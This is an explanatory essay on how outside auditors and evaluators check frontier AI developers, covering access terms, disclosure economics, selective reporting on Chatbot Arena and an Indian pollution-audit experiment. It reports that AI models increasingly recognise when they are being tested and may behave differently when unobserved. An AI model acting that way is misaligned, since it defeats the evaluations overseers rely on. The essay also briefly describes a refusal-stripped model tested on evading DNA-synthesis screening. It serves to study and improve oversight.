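# How outside auditors and advisers oversee AI developers they cannot direct or fully inspect

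## What an outside reviewer can see, say and change

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, sometimes let outside organisations examine those models, usually for a short time and on the company's terms. Before OpenAI publicly released Astra in 2026, it agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days with the model. SecureBio narrowed its plans and then received only four, NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum working conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

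SecureBio was acting as an outside reviewer, meaning an auditor, adviser or evaluator that does not belong to the organisation it examines and cannot give it orders. OpenAI was the client, which here means any organisation under review, whether or not it pays. Verification means establishing from evidence whether a client's claim is true. Influence means changing the client's conduct through the review. A reviewer can achieve either without the other. It may prove that a safeguard fails, but the client may ship the product anyway. A client may also fix something because of a reviewer's unproven suspicion.

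A reviewer can verify a claim only if it is specific enough to be false. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside work on frontier models measures the models and verifies little, partly because companies have made few claims that anyone could check. Their example of a claim not worth verifying is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". Several of them work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from the expansion of auditing they recommend. This is a reason for some caution about the recommendation, but it is less of a problem for their account of current practice, which draws partly on direct experience.

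### Roles that are easy to confuse

An advisory board gives opinions on a company's plans, usually at the company's request, and the company is free to ignore them. An evaluator tests a model and reports how it performed. An auditor judges whether a company's claims or conduct meet a standard, which may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own written policy. A regulator has legal powers to demand documents or impose fines, so it can give orders and is not an outside reviewer in the sense above. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are public bodies, but they count as evaluators here because they have tested frontier models with the developers' voluntary cooperation.

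Outside evaluators do several different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes three from practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Some evaluators confirm a developer's own tests by repeating them or checking the reasoning. Others try to disprove the developer's safety claims with methods they choose themselves. A third group supplies expertise or staff that the developer lacks, which the Forum acknowledges is less about evaluating safety claims. A reader who learns only that outsiders "tested" a model cannot know which of these jobs they did.

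Audits also differ by the relation between the examiner and the examined. In a first-party audit a company examines itself. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised this habit in a talk that Stanford HAI summarised in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In a second-party audit a customer examines its supplier, as when a bank inspects the vendor whose model it means to use. A third-party audit comes from an organisation that is neither the company nor its customer. (OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models, an arrangement that fits these labels badly, since each reviewer was the other's competitor.)

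The label "third-party" doesn't specify who commissioned the review. BABL AI, in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits. The standard distinguishes the roles of the party responsible for the thing examined, the party that commissions the examination and the practitioner who carries it out. A regulator can commission the examination, but for frontier models the company itself usually does. Brundage and colleagues would keep most auditing private, both because governments struggle to hire and retain the necessary specialists and to avoid giving any single institution all the power over AI oversight. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones.

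### The terms of an engagement

Five terms fix a reviewer's position, whatever its title.

- Access is what the reviewer may see and handle. For the tests behind SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions.
- Scope is the set of questions, systems and dates that the reviewer may examine. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on biology from 2 to 9 April 2026.
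- Payment is what the reviewer receives, and from whom. The evaluation non-profit METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does not pay for all the computing power it uses on their products, as NPR noted.
- The right to publish is the reviewer's freedom to report what it found. SecureBio lets developers ask it to remove confidential business information, and gives them no authority to remove bad results.
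- The last term is what follows if the client ignores a finding. European market authorities can order an unsafe product off the shelves, whereas an evaluator like SecureBio can publish its report and hope that someone acts on it.

Clients have more power than reviewers in settling all five. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the same report that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change that. Even an unpaid reviewer has something to lose, because evaluators want access to the next model. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Outsiders can rarely judge how much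 this matters in a given case because, as Brundage and colleagues report, developers and evaluators negotiate almost every contract privately and from scratch. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, so it is hard to know whether they are allowed to speak at all.

An outside reviewer's right to publish has several parts. SecureBio keeps control of the analysis and the write-up, and shows the developer its report in advance. If it removes anything, it indicates whether the removal materially affects the conclusions. It also aims to publish its own report alongside the company's, so that its findings don't appear only as a line in a company document. These are SecureBio's stated practices, and other evaluators may accept weaker terms.

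Reviewers choose to leave some information out of published reports. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency by default. But according to UK AISI's summary of its position, the institute would withhold sensitive test questions and techniques for defeating safeguards, because publishing them could help attackers or let the questions leak into the training data for new models. An omission is therefore weak evidence that the client pressured the reviewer, unless the report gives the reason for it.

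### Kinds of access

A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights. When a user sends it text, a computer combines the text with the weights, produces many intermediate values, called activations, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It then picks a fragment and repeats the process.

With black-box access, a reviewer sends text and reads the reply, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some intermediate signals, such as the model's output probabilities or the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the reviewer can then check how close it came to complying. White-box access adds the model's weights, full activations and design. The reviewer can search these for signs of a dangerous ability or a hidden habit without first finding a question that reveals it. Researchers have begun to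 measure how much auditors miss when they have less access.

Which version of the model the reviewer gets matters just as much. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening tools DNA manufacturers run on customers' orders. The version prepared for launch refused. A second version, from which OpenAI had removed both the filters and the trained tendency to refuse, scored higher on the task than any model SecureBio had tested before, although the method it found would be inconvenient for a criminal to use in practice. If SecureBio had tested only the launch version, it would have learned that the refusal worked in its test, but not how well the model could do the task.

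Many company claims concern people and procedures, which a reviewer cannot test by prompting a model. If a developer claims that its safety team completed every test required by company policy before approving a release, a reviewer would want to see the test logs and the record of the decision. The reviewer would also want to interview someone who took part, because staff under a deadline may not follow the written procedure. Incident logs help a reviewer judge whether safeguards that passed a test also worked in use. Training records help with the harder problem of detecting undisclosed training. Brundage and colleagues propose doing this through compute accounting, in which the reviewer compares the computing power the company had with the uses it has declared and looks for any that is unaccounted for.

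Reviewers had seen little of this by January 2026. Brundage and colleagues knew of no review that had gone beyond testing through the usual programming interface, some internal documents, the models' written reasoning, model versions that did not refuse requests, one staff interview and private assurances from the company on specific points. In September 2026, Anthropic said it would go further and have evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company with access like an employee's.

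### The dispute over access

Reviewers want more access mainly because failing to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists. The worst behaviour seen in testing is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and after four days of black-box access a reviewer can hardly tell whether a model lacks an ability or did not display it. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote, in a statement that NPR quoted, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Brundage and colleagues describe more mundane problems, such as providers substituting a weaker model when their servers are busy, or updating the model halfway through an evaluation, without telling the evaluator.

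Companies have several reasons to refuse outside reviewers access, some stronger than others. Training methods are trade secrets, and an auditor who serves several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Each additional person or machine with access to the weights gives thieves another way to steal them, and at least two frontier developers have already lost AI research secrets to theft. Logs contain users' personal data, which privacy law protects. Export controls may forbid a company to show certain material to foreign nationals. In the United States, legal privilege generally lets a company keep its confidential exchanges with its lawyers out of court, but the company may forfeit that protection by showing them to an outsider. A reviewer's frank memorandum can also later become evidence for a plaintiff. The Frontier Model Forum adds that repeating a developer's tests in full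 takes a great deal of time and computing, and may be impossible where the tests depend on infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share.

Secrecy and security seem to justify controlling what a reviewer takes away more than limiting what it sees. Companies already show comparably sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. AI developers could use the same precautions, such as non-disclosure agreements, monitored company laptops and rooms from which no files can be removed. Export controls and legal privilege are harder to address, because letting the wrong person see the material can itself violate the controls or waive the privilege.

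At present, the client decides whether its own refusal to provide evidence is justified. A financial auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that an AI auditor draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds material without adequate justification. Reviewers also do not fully trust companies with their tests. SecureBio keeps some tasks to itself and reports only summary scores, so that a developer cannot train a model to pass.

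### Models that never leave the company

A review of one released model can be correct and still mislead about the company. Developers keep many models at once, including research versions, previews for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product. Brundage and colleagues use "portfolio blindness" to mean the mistake of judging all of a company's models by the most visible one. They warn that developers might use some dangerous systems only internally, where tests of the public product would miss them. A reviewer also cannot request a model it doesn't know exists. Compute accounting would help reveal such models, but it is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect less intensive audits to accept the company's figures on trust.

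Reviewers may even have to trust what they are told about which model they are testing. SecureBio saw several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and based its main results on one "stated to be the representative launch candidate". Statistical fingerprinting of a model's outputs could check whether the tested version matches the one users receive. Brundage and colleagues list it among the methods for a more demanding audit.

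### What could the reviewer verify, and what changed?

Any review should be judged both on what it finds and on what the developer changes because of it, since a clear finding may not lead to a change. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations in June 2026, SecureBio tested its safeguards and found that it refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, compared with more than 90 per cent for the best models. SecureBio's summary includes no change that OpenAI made in response.

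Other reviews have had better results. The British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. This is one of the clearest cases of influence in the field. The effect of a review is often harder to trace. A company that expects one may strengthen its safeguards beforehand, leaving the reviewer nothing to report. If it makes a change after the review, it may have been planning to do so anyway.

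## When clients report selectively: disclosure theory and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others in a way that misleads readers about the whole. For example, a client that has run ten tests can publish only the two it likes. Even if both figures are accurate, readers will think better of the product than they should. Economists have studied selective reporting since the early 1980s, mostly by companies to investors, and they initially argued that it shouldn't work.

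### Why silence ought to be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose that sellers' products range in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each seller knows its product's quality and has a document that proves it. Buyers know that these documents exist, but sellers may keep them hidden. If no seller disclosed, buyers would assume the average of 50, so any seller above 50 would gain by disclosing. Buyers would then know that the remaining sellers lie between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. Sellers above 25 would now gain by disclosing, which would lower the average of the rest to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose.

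Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a short proof that the process cannot stop partway. Sellers stay silent only if their quality is below what buyers assume about silent sellers. The average quality of silent sellers is then lower than buyers assumed, so buyers will revise their assumption downwards.

If this worked everywhere, outside reviewers would need few powers. They could ask for the evidence and treat a refusal as a failed test. Brundage and colleagues' proposal that an auditor draw an adverse conclusion from an unjustified refusal turns the same inference into a rule. Unravelling depends on several assumptions, however:

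- The client certainly has evidence, and the audience knows it.
- Disclosure costs the client nothing.
- The client can hide evidence but cannot falsify it. (Smith notes that an auditor, or the threat of a lawsuit, may secure this.)
- The client knows what its audience would like to hear.
- The audience draws the right conclusion from silence.

The fourth assumption is easy to overlook. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes firms that withhold information when they are unsure what their audience prefers. An AI developer could be in this position if it didn't know whether a high score for hacking ability would attract customers or alarm regulators.

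### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. The cost might be the expense of verifying the evidence or the value of the secrets it would reveal to competitors. If the cost is 10 points on the same scale, a client of quality T gets T − 10 by disclosing. If every client below T stays silent, the audience values a silent client at the group's average, T/2. A client exactly at T is indifferent when T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20. Clients below 20 stay silent, and the audience correctly values them at 10 on average. With this spread of quality, the threshold is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 nobody discloses.

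When a company clearly has information but doesn't disclose it, Smith thinks the more likely explanation is the cost of disclosing. His examples include American companies that redact the contracts they must file with the securities regulator. He adds that disclosure doesn't raise the audience's opinion of firms on average, because silent firms lose what good firms gain. Each firm would therefore save money by committing in advance never to disclose. Outsiders might still benefit from the information, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the firms.

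### When nobody knows whether evidence exists

Ronald Dye dropped the first assumption in 1985. In his model, a client may have no evidence, and it cannot prove that it has none. A client with bad results can therefore withhold them, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from a client that has no results.

The size of the effect can be worked out on the same 0-to-100 scale. Let q be the probability that a client has evidence, and T the quality above which it discloses. Silent clients come from two groups. A share 1 − q of all clients have no evidence, and their average quality is 50. A share q × T/100 have evidence of a quality below T, and their average is T/2. The audience cannot tell the groups apart, so it values a silent client at the weighted average of the two:

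V = [50(1 − q) + (qT/100)(T/2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + qT/100]

A client exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so V = T. Writing t for T/100 and multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2 = (1 − q)t + qt²

which rearranges to

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0.

The positive solution of this quadratic is t = [√((1 − q)² + q(1 − q)) − (1 − q)]/q. The expression under the root equals (1 − q)(1 − q + q), or simply 1 − q. The threshold is therefore

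T = 100 × (√(1 − q) − (1 − q))/q.

For q = 0.75, the root is 0.5 and the threshold is 100 × 0.25/0.75, or 33.3. For q = 0.96, the root is 0.2 and the threshold is 100 × 0.16/0.96, or 16.7. The table gives two more values and shows what 100 clients would do in each case.

| Probability of evidence (q) | Threshold (T) | Clients with no evidence | Clients that hide evidence | Clients that disclose |
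|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 41.4 | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| 0.75 | 33.3 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.96 | 16.7 | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 1 | 9 | 90 |

At q = 0.75, half of the silent clients are hiding evidence, and even a perfectly rational audience can't tell which ones. Going down the table, the number of clients that hide evidence rises at first, because more clients have something to hide, but the range of quality they can hide shrinks throughout.

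A public register of tests begun would work by changing q. Suppose readers could see that a client had started a test, and knew that 96 per cent of such tests produce a usable result. The client could still hide a result below 16.7, but no longer one of 30. If the register were complete, readers would know that a client missing from it had no result to disclose, and wouldn't hold its silence against it. Researchers already register clinical trials, and Smith says drug trials fit Dye's model well because outsiders cannot predict when their results will arrive.

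Bad news from another source can also expose a client that has been hiding evidence. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) consider investors who learn something damaging on their own. Managers may then release a result that is less bad than investors now fear, revealing that they had withheld it. An outside reviewer that publishes its own alarming finding could have the same effect on a developer.

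These models leave out some reasons for candour. Smith points out that real managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for honesty, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. A developer that needs the same evaluators and regulators for its next AI model has similar reasons to be open, though it is hard to say how strong they are.

### Readers who don't notice what is missing

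Even when evidence certainly exists and disclosure is free, readers have to treat silence with suspicion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this, using a laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. On average, they also predicted receivers' responses fairly accurately. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

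Even a client that certainly has evidence can benefit from hiding poor results if some readers are credulous. Suppose half of its readers ignore silence and assume 50, while the other half reason correctly and assume T/2. If the client cares about the average opinion, it will be indifferent between disclosure and silence when T = 25 + T/4, so it will hide anything below 33.3. That is the same threshold as in Dye's model with q = 0.75. If only a fifth of readers are credulous, the threshold falls to 16.7.

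People need feedback to learn how to interpret silence, but someone who reads an AI developer's safety report seldom finds out later what the developer left out. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A register could do this by listing missing results next to the published ones, so that readers would not have to notice the gaps themselves.

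### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. Researchers from several universities launched it in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site converts the votes into scores using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. The gap between two models' scores gives the probability that voters will prefer one to the other. On a scale like the one used for chess ratings, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of votes.

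Chatbot Arena measures popularity, not safety, but it has the same structure as an outside review, with its operator, LMArena, as the reviewer and AI developers as the clients. LMArena let developers test models in private. The people voting had no stake in pleasing a developer, unlike pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, who softened their reports because their clients paid them. The problem here was selective reporting, which can mislead even when every measurement is honest.

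*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines data on about two million votes with records of 243 models from 42 developers. Because the released data left out private tests, the researchers collected another 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Under the Arena's rules, a vote is invalid if a model reveals its identity, so the collection did not distort the scores. However, the count of private models relies on the models' own answers.

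In the run-up to the release of Llama 4, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard. They found another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, making 43. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could see how each of its variants scored before choosing which to release. The public saw only the score of a released model. (The abstract of the version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider".)

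The team discloses that several of its members worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and that they began looking into the Arena after noticing that one of their own models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their interpretation, but LMArena did not dispute in its reply that private testing on this scale took place.

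### How much the best of many scores exaggerates

A model's score is its true level plus some luck, which depends on who voted and what they asked. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest score. If the luck follows a normal distribution, each copy has a 93.3 per cent chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 per cent, so the published score exceeds the model's true level by more than 1.5 standard deviations about half the time. The average excess is slightly larger, about 1.54 standard deviations, because a few very lucky scores pull it up.

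The exaggeration grows slowly as copies are added, from about 0.56 standard deviations for the better of two to 2.00 for the best of 27 and 2.25 for the best of 50. Singh and colleagues prove that the exaggeration occurs for any distribution with a finite average, provided that the scores vary and the developer submits at least two independent copies.

The researchers also tested this on the real Arena by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with margins of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation due to chance was about 11 points. The highest-scoring of ten identical copies would then score about 17 points above its true level, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 22 points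 above.

Developers don't normally submit identical copies. In a second trial, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The gap presumably reflects both luck and a real difference in how much voters liked the versions, but the experiment can't show how much of it comes from each.

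Singh and colleagues' simulation of the advantage is harder to use because they describe its result inconsistently. They assume a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and track the highest score as the number of variants grows. A summary of their findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the detailed account gives only about 50 from 20.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point figure. According to LMArena, the original plot came from drawing random numbers with an arbitrarily chosen spread, which alone determined the result. LMArena ran its own simulation based on Arena data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That gain would raise a model's share of votes against an equal opponent from 50 to about 51.6 per cent. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on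 Figure 7*, adds that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote on the released model, because the luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over.

LMArena's argument about luck is more convincing. Its 11 points imply a standard deviation of about 5, less than half that in the Aya-Vision-8B trial, which is plausible if each copy collected more votes. The 100-point figure could only come from large real differences between variants. But luck can add more than 11 points when there are fewer votes, because its effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. With 1,000 votes per variant instead of 3,000, the same 50 tests would produce a gain of about 19 points.

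LMArena also objected that the two identical Aya-Vision-8B copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were not meaningfully different. That is correct, and it means a developer that reports only the higher score gains from chance. Arena's official ranks take the margins into account, which limits the effect on rank but does not help readers who compare raw scores.

The larger disagreement is about real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the true scores of a developer's ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck in the voting adds error with a standard deviation of also 10 points. The combined standard deviation is about 14, so the highest score will on average be 22 points above the variants' average. About 11 of those points reflect a better model and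 would remain if new votes were collected, while the other 11 are due to luck.

Once enough fresh votes have come in, someone choosing among released models can ignore the discarded variants, but someone comparing developers still has to consider them. Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family gets many private attempts. LMArena responds that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew about the option. Either way, readers can't tell from a policy permitting private tests how many preceded a given score.

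A higher score may also reflect something other than a better model. After Meta released Llama 4, it emerged that the version it had entered in the Arena was customised to appeal to voters. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review and added Meta's downloadable version to the Arena. More votes would not have corrected the error, because voters were judging a different model from the one people could download.

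Private testing also lets developers collect Arena prompts. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of Arena prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. They then trained small models on Arena data. The largest share of such data raised a model's win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so this doesn't show an equal gain on the Arena itself. Still, the result illustrates why SecureBio withholds some of its test questions from developers.

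### What the rules require now

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every variant's score, with no right to retract, and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. They also asked developers to disclose how many variants they had tested. LMArena did not ban retraction or adopt a public cap, but it changed several other rules.

The first changes concerned the Arena's own omissions. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish a list of retired models from June 2025 and to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July, so that others could reproduce it. In later versions, it promises to share only "a fraction of the data".

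By September 2025, LMArena was labeling scores from votes on an unreleased model as preliminary until enough people had voted on the public version. This went further than its original plan, which was to label only the scores of developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel. New votes correct for lucky early scores, but a reader who sees the preliminary score on launch day may not return for the final one.

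The operator, now called Arena, added rules against substitution in the April 2026 version of its policy. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. The confirmation is an attestation, a client's formal statement that a fact is true, and the possibility of removal gives the client a reason to be accurate.

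The April 2026 rules still treat public and private tests differently. Once Arena begins testing a public model, it will not stop, and it publishes the score whatever the result. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and Arena sends the results only to the developer. Developers may still test several variants, and the rules don't require anyone to publish how many.

### Registering tests before they begin

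A register of tested variants would address this gap without requiring Arena to publish every score. Each entry would give the developer, the date, a label for the variant and, later, whether the test ended in a release, a rejection or a withdrawal. Readers could then discount a score they knew was the best of 27, instead of guessing how many variants the developer had tested. The number of entries would also show how much practice a developer had had on the test.

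The main objection is that even the existence of an unreleased model may be a trade secret. This is Verrecchia's cost of disclosure, and a register doesn't remove it. The operator could reduce it by keeping entries sealed until the developer released a model or a fixed period ran out. A second objection is that developers may test less if every attempt counts against them. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Listing attempts without condemning them would preserve most of those uses. Publishing the scores of rejected variants would go further, but at a higher disclosure cost.

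Safety tests need a register more than the Arena does, because a developer may need only one good result. If a weak safeguard has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that commissions five independent tests has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one pass, which it can then cite. SecureBio's freedom to publish bad results keeps developers from suppressing its findings, but readers still may not know whether the developer asked four other evaluators who lack that freedom, or ran the same test privately beforehand.

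Arena could easily keep a complete register because every test passes through its system. Evaluators could likewise register the engagements they accept. Tests that a developer runs on its own computers are harder to register because nobody outside sees them begin. A register of those tests would rely on the developer's word unless a reviewer could compare it with internal records.

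## Who pays the auditor: the pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

A reviewer can report a false result even when a register shows that the test took place. Reviewers have a reason to do so when the client prefers favourable reports and decides whom to hire next time. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a set of remedies in a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat.

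### How plants bought their audits

Farmers took the state government to court in 1995 for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, one of the experiment's funders. In response, the Gujarat High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the Board.

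The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the Board could remove auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

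To find out what the plants emitted, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to measure the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors working under the ordinary system had reported that 73 per cent of plants emitted suspended particulate matter, a mixture of fine particles and droplets in the air, at between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent of plants in that range. They found 59 per cent above the limit, compared with 7 per cent in the auditors' reports.

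The colleges' readings did not cluster below the limit as the auditors' had. Both sets would have clustered there if plants were cleaning up just enough to obey the law, or if the government had chosen a limit that most plants could barely meet. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Some auditors apparently wrote down a safe number even for these plants, because inventing a reading is cheaper than taking one. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

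### What the researchers changed

The sample consisted of all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. By lot, 233 of them moved to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed with the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
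- Back-checks: the engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- Pay for accuracy: in 2010 only, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

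To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged these figures separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor agreed with the back-checks on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

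### Fewer false reports and less pollution

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. But auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

The researchers could also compare audit firms with themselves, since 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010 worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved, and did more than select honest ones. (A stricter comparison, which subtracted the back-check readings from each firm's own, pointed the same way but rested on far fewer readings and wasn't statistically significant.)

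About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Accurate reports probably led to cleaner production mainly at these plants because their owners had a severe penalty to fear. The Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

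The size of this reduction is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues defend the larger figure because other samples from those plants were also far above average.

The reform also left a gap that resembles the selective disclosure of AI test results, because honest auditors cannot help when a plant files no report. In each year, between 26 and 36 per cent of the plants in each group submitted no audit, and the researchers suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the old system.

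### Which part of the reform mattered?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because the plants received them as a package and the sample was too small to test each alone. A simple calculation shows why the parts may depend on one another. Suppose an unfavourable report lowers the auditor's chance of being rehired by r, and future work for that client is worth F. Inventing the readings saves a cost c, and the plant may add a bribe b. If the regulator catches a false report with probability p, the auditor loses L. A false report then pays whenever

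rF + c + b > pL.

Suppose r is 50 per cent, F is 100, c is 20 and L is 1,000, and there is no bribe. The auditor gains 70 by lying, so lying is profitable if the chance of being caught is below 7 per cent. Random assignment reduces r to zero and the gain to 20, which lowers that threshold to 2 per cent. A bribe of 50 would raise it back to 7 per cent. Random assignment therefore still needs some checks on auditors' work. Checks alone are also weak, because a reputation for leniency attracts clients as long as they choose their own auditors.

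A higher fee raises L by making it more costly to lose one's licence, but it does little if nobody checks. In Gujarat the new fee was on average about 21,000 rupees higher than the old price, while starting to take real measurements added roughly 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. An auditor interested only in money would have kept the increase and continued to invent numbers.

There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Auditors had been under-reporting pollution, so their reports probably became more accurate, but the researchers did not randomise when the pay began, and something else may have changed that season. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that those reports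 might be checked too.

The trial therefore does not prove that changing who pays the auditor is enough. Gujarat has adopted only part of the package. Since January 2015 the Board has assigned auditors at random and set their fees, but 3ie found that by 2019 it had not introduced repeat measurements on site. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

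### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit ratings offer evidence on the effect of changing only who pays. Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay the American agencies for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. So for about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

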